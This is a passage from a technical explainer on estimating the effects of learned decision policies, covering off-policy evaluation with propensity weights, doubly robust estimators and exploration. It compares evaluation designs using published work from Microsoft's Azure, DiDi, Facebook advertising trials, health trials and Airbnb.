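For each visit k, the log must contain the visitor's characteristics xₖ, the offer aₖ, the outcome rₖ and the propensity p(aₖ|xₖ). Let b(a|x) be the baseline's probability of showing offer a to visitor x. Since the baseline is a fixed rule, this is 1 for one of the two offers and 0 for the other. The estimate of the baseline's conversion rate is

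(1/n) × Σₖ [b(aₖ|xₖ) / p(aₖ|xₖ)] × rₖ.

To see why this works, take one visitor x, and let r(x, a) be the average outcome when such a visitor sees offer a. The learned policy shows a with probability p(a|x), so the visitor's expected contribution is

Σₐ p(a|x) × [b(a|x) / p(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ b(a|x) × r(x, a).

The propensities cancel, and what remains is the average outcome under the baseline. Here are four logged decisions:

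| Visitor | Offer shown | Propensity | Baseline's offer | Weight | Bought? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | Free delivery | 0.5 | Free delivery | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Returning | 10% off | 0.5 | Free delivery | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| New | 10% off | 0.8 | 10% off | 1.25 | No | 0 |
| New | Free delivery | 0.2 | 10% off | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, so the baseline's estimated conversion rate is 2/4, or 50%. The learned policy converted three of the four visitors, or 75%, so its estimated effect is 25 percentage points. With four visitors, this estimate is nearly all noise, since a purchase in the third row would have raised the baseline's estimate to 81%.

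### Adding a prediction

Another approach, the "direct method", is to fit a model that predicts r(x, a) and average its predictions for the offers the baseline would have shown. This is less noisy, but Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that analysts usually fit such a model without regard to the policy they want to evaluate. The model may be accurate for offers the learned policy often shows but poor for those the baseline would have shown.

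The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a fixed baseline, each visitor contributes

prediction for the baseline's offer + weight × (actual outcome − prediction for the offer shown).

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of returning visitors buy when they see free delivery and that 30% of new visitors buy when they see the discount. The four contributions are then

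- 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4
- 0.6, with no correction because the weight is zero
- 0.3 + 1.25 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.075
- 0.3, again with no correction.

Their average is 55.6%, compared with 45% from the predictions alone. The prediction protects against noise, because a large weight now multiplies only the model's error instead of the whole outcome. The weighted correction protects against a bad model. If either the propensities or the predictions are right, the estimate is right on average. If both are wrong, the error for each offer is

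(1 − true propensity / recorded propensity) × error in the prediction.

If recorded propensities are 25% too high and predictions are 1 point too high, the estimate is 0.2 points too high. The analyst should fit the prediction model on separate records, because its errors would look smaller than they are if measured on the same records used to fit it.

### Some chance of every offer

The software should record each propensity when it makes the decision. A policy that retrains nightly may treat the same visitor differently on Monday and Tuesday, so reconstructing the propensities later would require every past version of the policy. Retraining doesn't invalidate the estimate, because Dudík and colleagues' proof allows the running policy to depend on everything that has happened so far.

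The method also needs overlap, which means that every offer the baseline would show a visitor must have had some chance of appearing under the learned policy. The shop's policy fails this condition because it always shows the offer with the higher estimate. Suppose the two policies choose different offers for one visitor in five. However much traffic the shop logs, it will have no record of how those visitors respond to the baseline's offer, and the estimator will count none of their purchases. If the baseline would have converted 11.5% of those visitors and 11.5% of the rest, the estimate is 0.8 × 11.5%, or 9.2%, and the policy's gain appears to be 2.8 points instead of 0.5.

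A little random exploration solves the problem. Suppose the policies disagree about 20,000 out of 100,000 visitors, and the shop chooses the offer by coin toss for a random 10% of this disagreement group. Half of the tosses pick the learned policy's offer, so each visitor in the group has a 5% chance of seeing the baseline's offer, and each record of a visitor who sees it counts 20 times. About 1,000 visitors see the baseline's offer, which loses the shop roughly 25 orders, and the estimated effect is accurate to about 0.4 points either way. An ordinary A/B test with the same 100,000 visitors has about the same precision but loses 250 orders, because it puts 50,000 people on the baseline. However, if the shop explores only where these two policies disagree, the log may be useless for evaluating a third.

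At Adobe, Theocharous and colleagues used separate random traffic for two banks. One campaign had seven offers, and a random strategy served about 20,000 of its 200,000 visits. The other had 12 offers, and the random strategy served 250,000 of its 4 million visits. They also made the policies they were evaluating pick a different offer 10% of the time. More randomness brings a policy closer to the random traffic, which makes it easier to evaluate but usually less effective. They therefore advise using the same amount of randomness in any two policies being compared.

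Some decisions reveal more than one outcome. *SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which must choose how long to wait, from one to ten minutes, before restarting an unresponsive machine. A wait of five minutes also shows what would have happened with a shorter wait. If the machine recovers after three minutes, the record shows the result of every possible wait. But a policy that never waits more than three minutes produces no evidence about machines that need four or more. In one check, the estimated cost of a candidate policy was 9% off its true value when the data had this kind of gap.

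Sayer explores by waiting the full ten minutes in, for example, 10% of decisions, and it weights each result by the inverse of its probability of being observed, which is never below 10%. If the system instead picked one of the ten waits at random in those decisions and observed only that wait's result, some results would have just a 1% chance of being observed.

All of these weights correct only for the current decision, not earlier ones. Customers who return in October have habits they formed under the learned policy, such as waiting for a discount. The shop can therefore use its log to estimate how the baseline would do with those customers, which is roughly what it would measure on the first day of a reversed test.

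### Sequences of decisions and policies that learn

To include the effects of earlier offers, the analyst can treat a customer's whole series of visits as one record. Its weight is the product of the weights at each visit:

b(a₁|x₁)/p(a₁|x₁) × b(a₂|x₂)/p(a₂|x₂) × … × b(a_T|x_T)/p(a_T|x_T).

If the running policy picks between two offers by coin toss, only one customer in 1,048,576 will see the baseline's offer on all 20 visits, and the estimate has to count that customer's purchases 1,048,576 times. An estimate from 100,000 customers would usually be zero and occasionally be enormous. The same problem occurs when the policies are similar, but it takes more visits to develop. If two policies have a 95% chance of making the same choice at each visit, they make the same choices across 50 visits only 8% of the time.

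Theocharous and colleagues used a simulator built from a large company's website data, with two classes of advertisement and sequences of 20 visits. When advertisements were chosen at random, only 0.38% of visits led to a click, so more than nine in ten sequences had no clicks. In most of their applications, they weight each click only by the choices made up to that point. A click on the third visit then has a weight of 8 (2³) instead of 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The estimate remains unbiased, but late outcomes are still very noisy.

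A policy that learns is even harder to evaluate, because it would have collected and learned from different results than those in the log. One method starts the policy with an empty memory and presents the logged visitors one at a time. If the policy makes the logged choice, it learns from the logged outcome; otherwise, the analyst discards the record. With 20 offers shown at random, 100,000 records yield only about 5,000 decisions. Dudík and colleagues combine this method with doubly robust estimation and accept a small bias to keep more of the records. This made evaluation roughly ten times better in their experiments.

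The shop wants to evaluate the fixed baseline, and a learning policy's log can be good evidence about that. Evaluating the learning policy from the baseline's log would be much harder, and impossible if the baseline never varied its offers.

### Logs from an earlier month

October's log provides an estimate of the baseline's value in October. Using September's log instead would reintroduce the error of a before-and-after comparison, however good the propensities. Microsoft used this kind of estimate to measure how quickly a news policy went out of date, and its figures show how large the error can be within a day or two.

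Theocharous and colleagues give another example, from a hotel and entertainment company. They used about 300,000 visits over several days to estimate how often visitors would have clicked under a new policy. The estimated click rate began near 10%, fell almost to zero and then recovered to about its starting level. An average over all past visits follows such swings too slowly to be a useful forecast.

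They estimate the policy's value for each hour by inverse propensity, then forecast it with an ARIMA model, a standard tool that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecasting errors. On the hotel data, the model's typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the average of all earlier estimates. On data from a bank, where the click rate was stable, the two methods did equally well. These errors include noise in the estimates themselves, since nobody knows the policy's true value in any hour. They also tested forecasts only one step ahead, which is much easier than predicting next quarter.

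A forecast like this assumes that the changes would have happened whichever policy was running. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the next day's score for both. If the robot mostly ran while it collected the data, the estimated value of walking falls day by day, and an ordinary forecast continues the decline. But a robot that switched to walking would stop causing the damage. The same could happen at the shop if customers were learning to wait for the learned policy's discounts. The baseline's estimated value would fall, but the cause would disappear once the shop went back to the baseline.

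Their method, called OPEN, divides the history into episodes, such as days, and proceeds as follows:

1. Use propensities to estimate how the policy of interest would have scored in each past episode.
2. Use them again to estimate how its score would have changed from one episode to the next if that policy had been running in between.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the next score from the current one, and apply it repeatedly to forecast future scores.

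Noise in the estimated scores biases the third step. If the error is as large as the scores themselves, ordinary regression estimates the relationship at only half its true strength, even with unlimited data. OPEN therefore first predicts each score from the one before it and uses that smoother prediction in the regression instead. The earlier score serves as an instrumental variable, meaning it is related to the current score but not to the error in estimating it.

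Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine wears out, a diabetes patient whose body changes over time, and a fleet of air ambulances subject to both outside changes and wear. A method that ignored drift became more biased as the changes got faster. One designed only for outside changes did better, but OPEN generally did best. OPEN was more accurate even in the diabetes simulation, where all the changes came from outside, apparently because the other method was more sensitive to its settings. When conditions changed quickly, OPEN's estimates were sometimes still very noisy.

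OPEN also makes the strong assumption that the way conditions change stays the same. A policy's next score may depend on its recent scores and on which policy is running, but that relationship must not shift. A rival's website failing for the first time would violate this assumption. OPEN is therefore better suited to gradual changes such as wear or habit than to the one-off shocks that often make a launch's effect hard to measure.

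### Microsoft's approach to changing conditions

Sayer handles drift by continuing to explore and retraining on recent data. Lécuyer and colleagues tested this on about 13,500 incidents from two months when Azure always waited ten minutes, so they knew what would have happened with any shorter wait. They divided the incidents into three periods. In the first, Azure was phasing out a type of server, and in the third, it introduced a major software upgrade.

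A policy trained on the first period cut the cost of downtime by 26.5% in the second, relative to always waiting ten minutes. The same policy achieved much less in the third. Other versions retrained on what they had observed in the second period:

| Policy in the third period | Cut in downtime cost |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first period and never updated | 8.6% |
| Retrained without exploration, predicting the missing outcomes | 7.6% |
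| Retrained with exploration and ordinary inverse-propensity weights | 8.5% |
| Retrained with Sayer | 14.7% |
| Retrained with every outcome known | 15.5% |

Fresh data without exploration was no more useful than old data with complete outcomes. The methods without exploration also ranked Sayer's policy incorrectly against others when the researchers used third-period logs to estimate how each policy would have performed. Inverse propensity and Sayer both gave unbiased estimates, but Sayer's were less noisy.

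For a second system, which creates groups of virtual machines, the team also ran a live prototype on replayed requests. Creation times in Azure vary a lot over time, so the team randomly assigned each request to one of three policies. Sayer had the lowest cost throughout.

### Using agreement to sharpen an A/B test

The same weights can make an A/B test more precise by removing the noise from visitors who would see the same offer under either policy.

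Jeunen does this by treating the whole test as one policy that mixes the other two. Let L(a|x) be the learned policy's probability of showing offer a, and let s be its share of the traffic. Each outcome gets the weight

[L(a|x) − b(a|x)] / [s × L(a|x) + (1 − s) × b(a|x)].

If both policies are equally likely to show the offer, the weight is zero. If only the learned policy would show it, the weight is 1/s, and if only the baseline would, it is −1/(1 − s), as in an ordinary test. If the shop first subtracts a suitable constant from the outcomes, the estimate is never noisier than the usual difference between groups, and it is less noisy whenever the policies overlap and outcomes vary within the overlap. With 100,000 visitors, if the policies disagree on one in five, the shop could measure its half-point effect to within about 0.2 points either way instead of 0.4.

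How much off-policy estimation reduces variance depends on how similar the policies are. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, simulated tests with ten possible actions and two groups of equal size. The best version of their estimator cut the variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were very similar, 2.8 when they were moderately different and 1.1 when they were very different. For very similar policies, the factor rose to 27 when one group was four times as large as the other, because the estimator uses the larger group's data to help evaluate both policies.

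The benefit shrinks with longer sequences here too. Sakhi and colleagues simulated users who got bored with repeated recommendations, and estimated the propensities from the data. Their basic formula worked well over a few recommendations but failed over longer sequences because small errors in the propensities multiplied. A version that moves towards the ordinary comparison when the propensities are unreliable beat that comparison at every length up to 32 recommendations, but only modestly for the longest sequences.

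An uneven traffic split can also reduce variance. In one of Jeunen's simulations, the control nearly always chose one safe action while the new policy tried many. Giving the new policy 81% of the traffic reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split. Using predictions reduced it more. A doubly robust estimator whose model concentrated on cases where the policies disagreed had 75% less variance than an estimator without a model, and 8% less than one with an ordinary model.

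Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, go further and stop assigning users to policies at all. For each user, the test draws an action with probability proportional to

|L(a|x) − b(a|x)| × √(average squared prediction error for that action).

It therefore concentrates on actions that one policy favours much more than the other and whose results are hard to predict. In simulations, the version with a full prediction model needed 39–51% of the traffic to match the accuracy of a balanced A/B test. With 10,000 users, it was 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely to detect a real effect. The example shop would gain little over Jeunen's weights, because it has only two offers and neither policy randomises. A recommender with hundreds of items would gain more.

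The evidence for these reductions comes from simulations, and real systems can violate the assumption behind them, which is that a policy affects customers only through the offers it chooses. If the learned policy makes the page load more slowly, for example, it loses orders even from visitors who see the same offer under both policies. An ordinary A/B test counts that loss, but the new estimator misses it because it gives those visitors a weight of zero. The shop should therefore report the ordinary difference as well, at least until it has checked the assumption.

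## Results when two designs measured the same thing

Companies rarely evaluate the same policy with two designs. When they do, the gap between the results is evidence of how much to trust the weaker design. The ride-hailing company DiDi evaluated a learned dispatcher twice and found gains of 1.3% and 5.3%.

### DiDi's dispatcher before and after launch

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy that, like Lyft's, chooses matches based on a driver's likely future earnings as well as the fare. The baseline was a standard rule based only on the current match.

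The first evaluation was a two-week switchback in five cities, with the two policies alternating every three hours:

| City | Ride requests (millions) | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II | 6.1 | +1.255% | +0.680% |
| IV | 1.0 | +0.279% | +0.453% |
| V | 0.5 | −0.739% | −0.822% |
| VI | 0.2 | +0.145% | −1.102% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | +1.342% | +0.422% |

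Two cities supplied 86% of the requests, so they largely determine the average. If each city counted equally, the gain in income would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the policy helps less in small cities because drivers and riders there are sparse, which makes a simple rule quite efficient. They give no confidence intervals, so the loss in City V could be due to chance.

In late December 2021, DiDi launched the policy throughout one major city. The team used synthetic difference-in-differences to compare that city with a weighted average of 36 others in the region that still had the old rule. The outcome, an undisclosed blend of the company's performance measures, was about 5.3% higher than the comparison predicted.

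The two results need not conflict, because they cover different outcomes, places and dates. The switchback also tested a limited version of the policy, under operating constraints that DiDi had tuned for the old rule. Differences between cities could account for much of the gap, since the switchback gains spanned a range of 2.7 percentage points.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues add that alternating between policies usually understates long-term effects, and this error could be large. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. If DiDi's markets adjusted at the pace assumed in the earlier table of block lengths, alternating three-hour blocks would capture only about 40% of the effect. The measured gain of 1.3% would then mean a true gain of 3.4%, and City I's 2.0% would mean 5.0%. Nobody has shown that carryover was this strong at DiDi, but if it was, it could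 explain a gap of this size.

The launch estimate covers a short period in a single city, which DiDi did not choose at random, and it includes the effect of anything else that changed only there. The team acknowledges that shifts in supply and demand may have contributed to the gain and that a firm conclusion would need more time. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis for each of the 36 other cities, as if the policy had launched there on the same day. If several showed a 5% "gain", the launch city's result would not be unusual.

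DiDi could have made the two estimates comparable by running a switchback with longer blocks in the launch city shortly before the launch, using the same version of the policy, and reporting driver income both times. Any remaining gap would then have come from drift, slow effects of the policy or an error in one of the designs.

DiDi's simulator allows a closer comparison because the team used it to predict the same measures in two of the same cities. For driver income, it predicted gains of 4.28% in City I and 1.36% in City II, while the switchback measured 1.98% and 1.26%. For the completion rate, it predicted gains of 3.57% and 1.64%, while the switchback measured 0.26% and 0.68%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues call the simulation fairly realistic because the signs match. That description is generous, because one prediction was about 14 times the measured gain. However, the simulator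 tested the full algorithm, and the switchback may have understated the algorithm's benefit.

### Advertising trials on Facebook

None of DiDi's figures is reliable enough to check the others against. Facebook's advertising experiments provide a better standard, because the company randomly prevented part of each campaign's audience from seeing the advertisement. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 of these experiments, which had a median length of 30 days and a median size of over 7 million users. Many measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 results to compare.

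The researchers set aside each control group and tried to recover the result without it. They compared people who saw the advertisement with people who could have seen it but did not, and adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics. One method, matching, grouped people with a similar estimated probability of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also used a model that predicted each person's outcome. The table gives median lifts, where lift is the percentage increase over what the people who saw the advertisement would have done without it:

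| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle step, such as adding a product to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The errors in the last column are larger than the gaps between the medians because some estimates were too high and others too low. The estimates differed significantly from the trial's result in 75% of cases for double machine learning and 89% for matching.

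The main cause is selection. Facebook's advertising auctions favour users who are likely to take the action the advertiser wants, and people who spend more time online both see more advertisements and buy more. The data included Facebook's prediction of each user's response, but not the details of every auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore think the problem lies more in the data than in the models.

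Adjustment with double machine learning did help, coming closer to the trial result than a raw comparison in roughly four-fifths of cases. Errors tended to be smaller when a campaign sought new customers instead of people who already knew the advertiser, when few people would have acted without the advertisement, and when a larger share of the audience had not seen it. Even under these conditions, the average error remained high. An earlier study of 15 Facebook trials was just as discouraging, concluding that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects" (quoted in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, 2019).

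Drift can't explain these errors, because both groups were on Facebook during the same campaign. The errors arose because a learned system decided who saw the advertisement, and a shop's learned policy creates the same kind of selection when it decides who sees an offer. The example shop's half-point gain is a lift of about 4%, close to the median purchase lift in the trials. If a similar observational comparison gave the shop a lift of 24%, it would report a gain of about 2.8 points.

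Gordon and colleagues had to estimate each user's probability of seeing the advertisement, so their results provide little evidence about how well off-policy evaluation works when a company has logged the probabilities it used.

### Health trials without their control groups

Interrupted time series came closer to randomised results in a small set of health trials. In *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable* (2015), Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues took trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. They discarded the control groups and analysed the rest as if each organisation had introduced a change on a certain date. They summarised each series as one number, the gap between the old trend and the new one halfway through the period after the change.

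Data were obtained for 19 of 524 potentially relevant trials, and eight of those were usable. One of the eight tested two interventions, so there were nine comparisons in total. In eight of the nine, the 95% confidence intervals from the different methods overlapped.

That is a weak test of agreement. In a trial of special hospital units for patients with chest pain, the outcome was the share of those patients whom the hospital admitted. The results, in percentage points, were:

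| Analysis | Change in admissions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | +1.5 | −2.7 to 5.8 |
| Time series without the control group | −5.2 | −9.0 to −1.3 |
| Time series of the difference between the groups | −8.1 | −14.6 to −1.6 |

All three intervals overlap, so this trial counts as agreement. But a hospital manager would conclude from the first row that the units had no clear effect and from the second that they prevented many admissions. Some of the other series had so few data points that their intervals were too wide to reveal much disagreement.

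It is also unclear which row is right. Before the units opened, admissions were rising slightly in the hospitals that would get them and falling slightly in the others. The standard trial analysis did not account for these trends, and Fretheim and colleagues treat the time-series results as evidence of a real benefit. But the trend fitted to the 11 earlier time points may not have continued in a straight line. A randomised result is a good benchmark only if the trial is large enough, and the interval here spans 8.5 points.

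The methods agreed most convincingly in a trial of software that alerted doctors to medical problems missing from a patient's record. The number of problems doctors recorded jumped when the alerts began but barely changed in the control group, and all the methods gave similar estimates. The time series also showed the effect fading, which a single average for the whole trial would have hidden. The effect probably faded because doctors had first worked through a backlog.

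The clearest failure came from a trial that added short educational messages to the diabetes test results that doctors received. The share of patients who met a blood-sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began, both among patients whose doctors received them and among patients whose doctors did not. Fretheim and colleagues could not find a plausible explanation for the simultaneous change. A time series of the treated group alone made the messages look effective, even though it was the longest series in the study, with 24 time points before the messages and 35 after. When they subtracted the control group's results from the treated group's at each point, the time series agreed with the trial.

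A shop with only its own records could make the same mistake, and might not find the cause by searching the news or its release notes. In these trials, a time series worked best when the change was large and sudden and nothing else happened on the same date. The series itself can show only whether the change was large and sudden. A learned policy that adds half a point, perhaps gradually as it trains, would often not produce such a change.

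### Two ways of randomising at Airbnb

Even two randomised designs can give different results. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from March 2019 in which Airbnb raised its platform fee on some listings. A guest who avoids the higher fee by booking a similar flat nearby counts twice in the comparison, once as a booking lost from the higher-fee group and once as a booking gained by the other group. The same happened with customers who moved between the example shop's regional sites.

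To measure this error, the researchers used software to group about 2.6 million listings into clusters of up to 1,000, putting together those that people tended to view in the same search session. They then randomly assigned each cluster to one of two designs. In a quarter of the clusters, a separate coin toss decided whether each listing got the higher fee. In the other three-quarters, one toss decided for the whole cluster, so close substitutes usually had the same fee.

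Over six days, the estimated loss was 0.345 bookings per listing with individual randomisation and 0.277 with cluster randomisation. The difference of 0.068 is 19.76% of the estimate from individual randomisation, with an interval from about 11% to 29%. The true bias is probably larger, because some guests still move between clusters. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that simple marketplace tests can overstate an effect by up to 100%.

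Both designs correctly showed that higher fees reduce bookings. To set the best fee, Airbnb also needs to know how much bookings fall, and the individual test would have overstated how sensitive guests are to price.

The bias appeared to be larger where there were few searches for each available night (about 29%) than where there were many (12%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller bias in busy markets would make sense, because if guests will eventually book every listing anyway, a higher fee on one can't shift many bookings to another. The bias also did not differ significantly between areas where the clusters separated substitutes well and areas where they did so badly.

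Clustering reduced precision. The clustered part of the experiment had three times as many listings as the individual part, but its standard error was only slightly smaller (0.012 against 0.013).

### Applying the results to learned policies

Airbnb's 20% cannot be used as a correction factor at other companies. The fee increase made every treated listing less attractive, and many of Holtz and colleagues' theoretical results apply only when a change pushes demand in one direction. A learned pricing policy would raise some prices and lower others. It might also train on bookings from both groups, which would add symbiosis bias. The Airbnb experiment could not detect that bias because a fixed fee is not trained on data.

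The health trials are further from testing a learned policy. Most of them tested changes in medical practice, such as education for doctors or a new way to prevent falls. The closest case was the alert software, which followed written rules and did not learn. These trials offer some evidence about how well time series analyses account for outside events, but none about how well they account for a policy that keeps changing after launch.

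The evaluation of CHARTwatch, the learned hospital alert system discussed earlier, used both a before-and-after comparison and difference-in-differences. The two estimates were similar, which suggests that a general improvement in the hospital did not produce most of the apparent benefit. However, the difference-in-differences estimate was very imprecise, and neither design was randomised, so the same error could affect both.

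A company could adapt Airbnb's approach to a learned policy by randomising individual users in some regions and whole regions elsewhere, with separate training data for each part of the experiment. However, the experiment would have to be large. If interference inflated the example shop's half-point gain by 0.1 points, the shop would need about 13 million visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the two designs, and more to make up for the precision lost by randomising whole regions.
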